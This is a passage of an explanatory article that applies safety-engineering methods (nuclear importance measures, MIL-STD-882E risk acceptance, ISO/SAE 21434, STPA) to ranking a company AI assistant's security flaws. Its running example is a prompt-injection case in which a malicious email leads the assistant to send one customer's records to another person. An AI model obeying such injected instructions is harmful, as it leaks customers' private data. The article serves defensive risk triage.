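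The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted this method for trial use in 2006. Under its rule, a part labelled "safety-related" can be exempt from some special requirements if it contributes little to safety, and a part without the label can still count as significant to safety. The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*. The label "test" on the company's machine could similarly mislead a team about how much the machine matters.

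*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), by the regulator's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, warned that the measures depend heavily on the quality of the risk model, that a group of parts can matter even if no single part does, and that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. At some plants, for example, a component qualified only if it exceeded 0.005 on the first measure and 2 on the second, or if either figure was extremely high. Valve A would not qualify if only its own failures counted towards the second figure.

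NEI deals with some of this uncertainty by having analysts recalculate with very high and very low rates of human error and shared failures. A component that stays below the thresholds still goes to a panel of experts before anyone classes it as unimportant.

No company is likely to have such a detailed model of its AI system, but rough figures can still be useful. Suppose the company has limited the assistant to emailing addresses in the company's customer records, and the total expected loss is now $100,000 a year. The loss would be $90,000 if the limit worked perfectly and $250,000 without it. The limit's Fussell-Vesely importance is therefore 0.1 and its risk achievement worth is 2.5. Improving the limit would save at most $10,000 a year, while removing it would add $150,000 a year to the expected loss. Because the limit is a working defence, it would not appear on a list of flaws. The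 team should therefore keep a separate list of defences that nobody may remove without its approval.

### Who may accept a risk

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, sorts hazards by severity and likelihood. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. The thresholds for critical and marginal hazards are losses of $1 million and $100,000, or progressively less serious injuries.

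| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

This is a risk matrix, so it can put risks in the wrong order, as Cox showed. More usefully, the risk level determines who may accept the risk. Military policy has traditionally reserved high risks for a service's top acquisition official and serious ones for an executive who oversees several programmes. The manager of a single programme may accept medium and low risks. A representative of the equipment's users must also agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

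The company's email flaw could cost $2 million, so its severity is "critical." With a 10% chance each year, a leak could well happen at some point while the assistant is in use, so "occasional" seems a reasonable likelihood rating. Together, these ratings make the risk "serious." If the company copied the military's rule, the manager who runs the assistant could not decide alone to leave the flaw unfixed. That restriction would be sensible because the manager benefits from keeping the assistant running, while customers bear much of the harm from a leak.

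MIL-STD-882E treats software differently, because past data can't reliably show how likely a software function is to fail. It combines severity with how much control the software has, from full autonomy to no role in safety. AIVSS also rates autonomy, but MIL-STD-882E uses the combined rating to decide how thoroughly to analyse and test the software. DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance for aircraft software, bases that decision on severity alone.

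Less autonomy doesn't always make a system safer. Pilots have sometimes misunderstood what a partly automated cockpit was doing, with dangerous results. A company that adds a human approval step should therefore test whether people catch the AI assistant's mistakes before assuming that the step greatly reduces risk.

### Methods that join safety and security

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for vehicle cybersecurity, teams rate risk from 1 to 5 by combining the impact of an attack with its feasibility. Impact covers safety, money, the vehicle's operation and privacy. To judge feasibility, a team can consider how much time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attacker would need, or use the exploitability metrics in CVSS. In the standard's example matrix, an attack with a severe impact gets a 5 if its feasibility is high and a 2 if its feasibility is very low.

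Feasibility is easier to judge than probability when there are no records of past attacks. The email flaw would rate high because an attacker needs only an email account and some patience, even though no outsider is known to have tried. The knowledge-base flaw would rate lower because the attacker needs a privileged employee's access. But a feasibility rating doesn't account for whether anyone wants to carry out the attack, and it can rise quickly if an AI agent supplies the time and expertise.

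Idaho National Laboratory's method, consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, starts from the outcomes an organisation can't tolerate. It has four steps:

1. List the worst events that a cyberattack could cause and rank them by consequences such as injuries, cost and duration.
2. Map the equipment, software, people and suppliers involved in each event.
3. Work out how a skilled attacker could cause it, assuming the attacker can get into the network.
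4. Change the system so that the event can't happen or does less damage, ideally with protection that software can't override, such as a mechanical pressure-relief valve.

The third step resembles building an attack tree. The first ranking doesn't include likelihood, so a disaster doesn't rank lower just because it has never happened.

Suppose the company decides that losing its whole customer database would be intolerable. The email flaw and the model server flaw could both cause that loss, because both give an attacker the assistant's access. If the database itself released only a few records an hour to the assistant's account, an attack through either flaw would do less damage. A team working through its flaws one at a time could easily miss this fix. The method would help little with the long chat, though, because a few wrong answers would never be intolerable. The method works better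 as an occasional review than as a replacement for weekly triage.

### Consequence thresholds for AI

MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) proposed a similar approach for infrastructure such as power and water. It recommended that the US government define unacceptable consequences before deciding whether to use AI for a vital function and how strictly to secure it. Officials would first find the sectors that depended on AI, then the functions within them whose disruption could be disastrous, and finally the hardware and software that needed protection.

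MITRE modeled its proposal on a 2013 executive order under which officials identified the infrastructure companies where a cyberattack could be catastrophic. It suggested thresholds based on deaths, economic damage or the loss of vital national functions. It acknowledged that any number would be somewhat arbitrary and preferred to reuse the government's existing thresholds for consistency. It also suggested paying special attention to widely used AI models, because one flaw could affect dozens of industries.

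MITRE warned that a decade of voluntary cybersecurity standards had not produced a common minimum across infrastructure sectors. The US has nevertheless relied mainly on voluntary guidance for AI since then. The Department of Homeland Security published guidelines for infrastructure operators in 2024, and CISA and foreign partners published principles for AI in industrial control systems in December 2025. Neither document set the kind of numerical threshold MITRE envisioned.

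The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems by use. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Cybersecurity requirements for these systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

A 2025 California law on the most capable AI models came closer to setting a consequence threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But the law applies to the models' developers, not to infrastructure operators, and it mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage such risks and to report serious incidents.

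Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also published frontier safety frameworks that link stronger safeguards to thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model with "high" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. These thresholds are too broad to rank a company's flaws, but a company can set its own. For instance, it could decide in advance that any agent able to issue refunds must pass a security test before customers can use it.

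### Five differences from AI security triage

The table compares how each method is typically used:

| Method | Adversary who adapts | Measurable failure rates | System changes | When ranking happens | Can severity outweigh low likelihood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Not considered | Often | Slowly | Mostly before production | Usually, under action priorities |
| ISO 26262 | Not considered | For hardware | Slowly | From the concept stage | Only partly |
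| Nuclear importance measures | Not usually considered | For many components | Slowly | Often during operation | Yes, through risk achievement worth |
| MIL-STD-882E | Not the main concern | For hardware | Slowly | From design onwards | Partly |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Partly, through feasibility | Not required | Through software updates | From the concept stage | Partly |
| Idaho's method | Yes | Not required | Slowly | Often during operation | Yes |
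| AI security triage | Yes | Rarely | Often weekly or faster | Mostly after deployment | Depends on the method |

Security teams lack reliable failure rates, which makes it hard to copy the older methods directly. A valve's failure rate in a thousand tests is a good guide to the next test if the valve and its conditions stay the same. The company's testers can also measure how often a malicious email works, but the result may not hold after a model update or against an attacker who words the email differently.

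Looking for failed parts can also miss the problem. Van Eikema Hommes points out that a system can be unsafe even when no component fails, and that software errors come from design, not wear. In the email flaw, for example, the mailbox delivers the message, the database returns the records, and the mail tool sends them, all as designed. An FMEA of each part on its own could find nothing wrong.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), one of the methods Becker and colleagues used, avoids this by looking for unsafe actions. For the assistant, one such action would be sending a customer's records to someone else. The team would then ask what could lead to that action, including malicious emails and ordinary bugs. STPA helps find hazards but doesn't rank them, so the team would still need an estimate of the loss or a decision tree.

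The timing of the ranking also affects which fixes are available. Before launch, the company could design the assistant without access to old support requests. Once staff and customers rely on that access, removing it is harder, and the team has to weigh that work against every other fix on its list. AI teams can't do all their ranking in advance, because new attacks and model updates keep appearing, but they could do much more of it whenever someone proposes a new tool or data source.

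### Whether AI teams should borrow safety methods

A good reason to borrow from safety engineering is that it offers rules for choosing a fix as well as for ranking a problem. MIL-STD-882E lists types of fix in order of preference, which the company could apply to its email flaw:

| Order of preference | Example for the email flaw |
|---|---|
| 1. Eliminate the hazard | Remove the assistant's access to customer records |
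| 2. Change the design to reduce the risk | Let it read only the record of the customer it is helping |
| 3. Add a safety device | Block emails that contain another customer's data |
| 4. Add a warning | Alert staff when it sends an unusual amount of data |
| 5. Rely on procedures and training | Teach staff to check its replies |

This order is useful because a team in a hurry may be tempted to use filters and warnings, which leave the dangerous access in place. The team can still choose a weaker fix, since removing access to customer records might make the assistant useless, but it has to explain why it rejected the stronger ones.

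Critics can fairly object that these methods were developed for accidents rather than attacks. A low occurrence rating based on past failures may not reflect the risk from an attacker who has just found a new technique. The system can also change before the analysis is finished. These are strong objections to importing failure probabilities or building a nuclear-style model for one customer-service assistant. They are much weaker objections to naming who may accept a risk, checking for shared failures, or ranking an agent's permissions before launch, none of which requires a precise probability.

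Ranking by severity alone protects against underestimating a rare disaster, but it can delay more urgent repairs. A reasonable compromise is to consider separately any losses the company could not survive, and require safeguards against them even when they seem unlikely. The team can then rank its remaining fixes by their saving per day.
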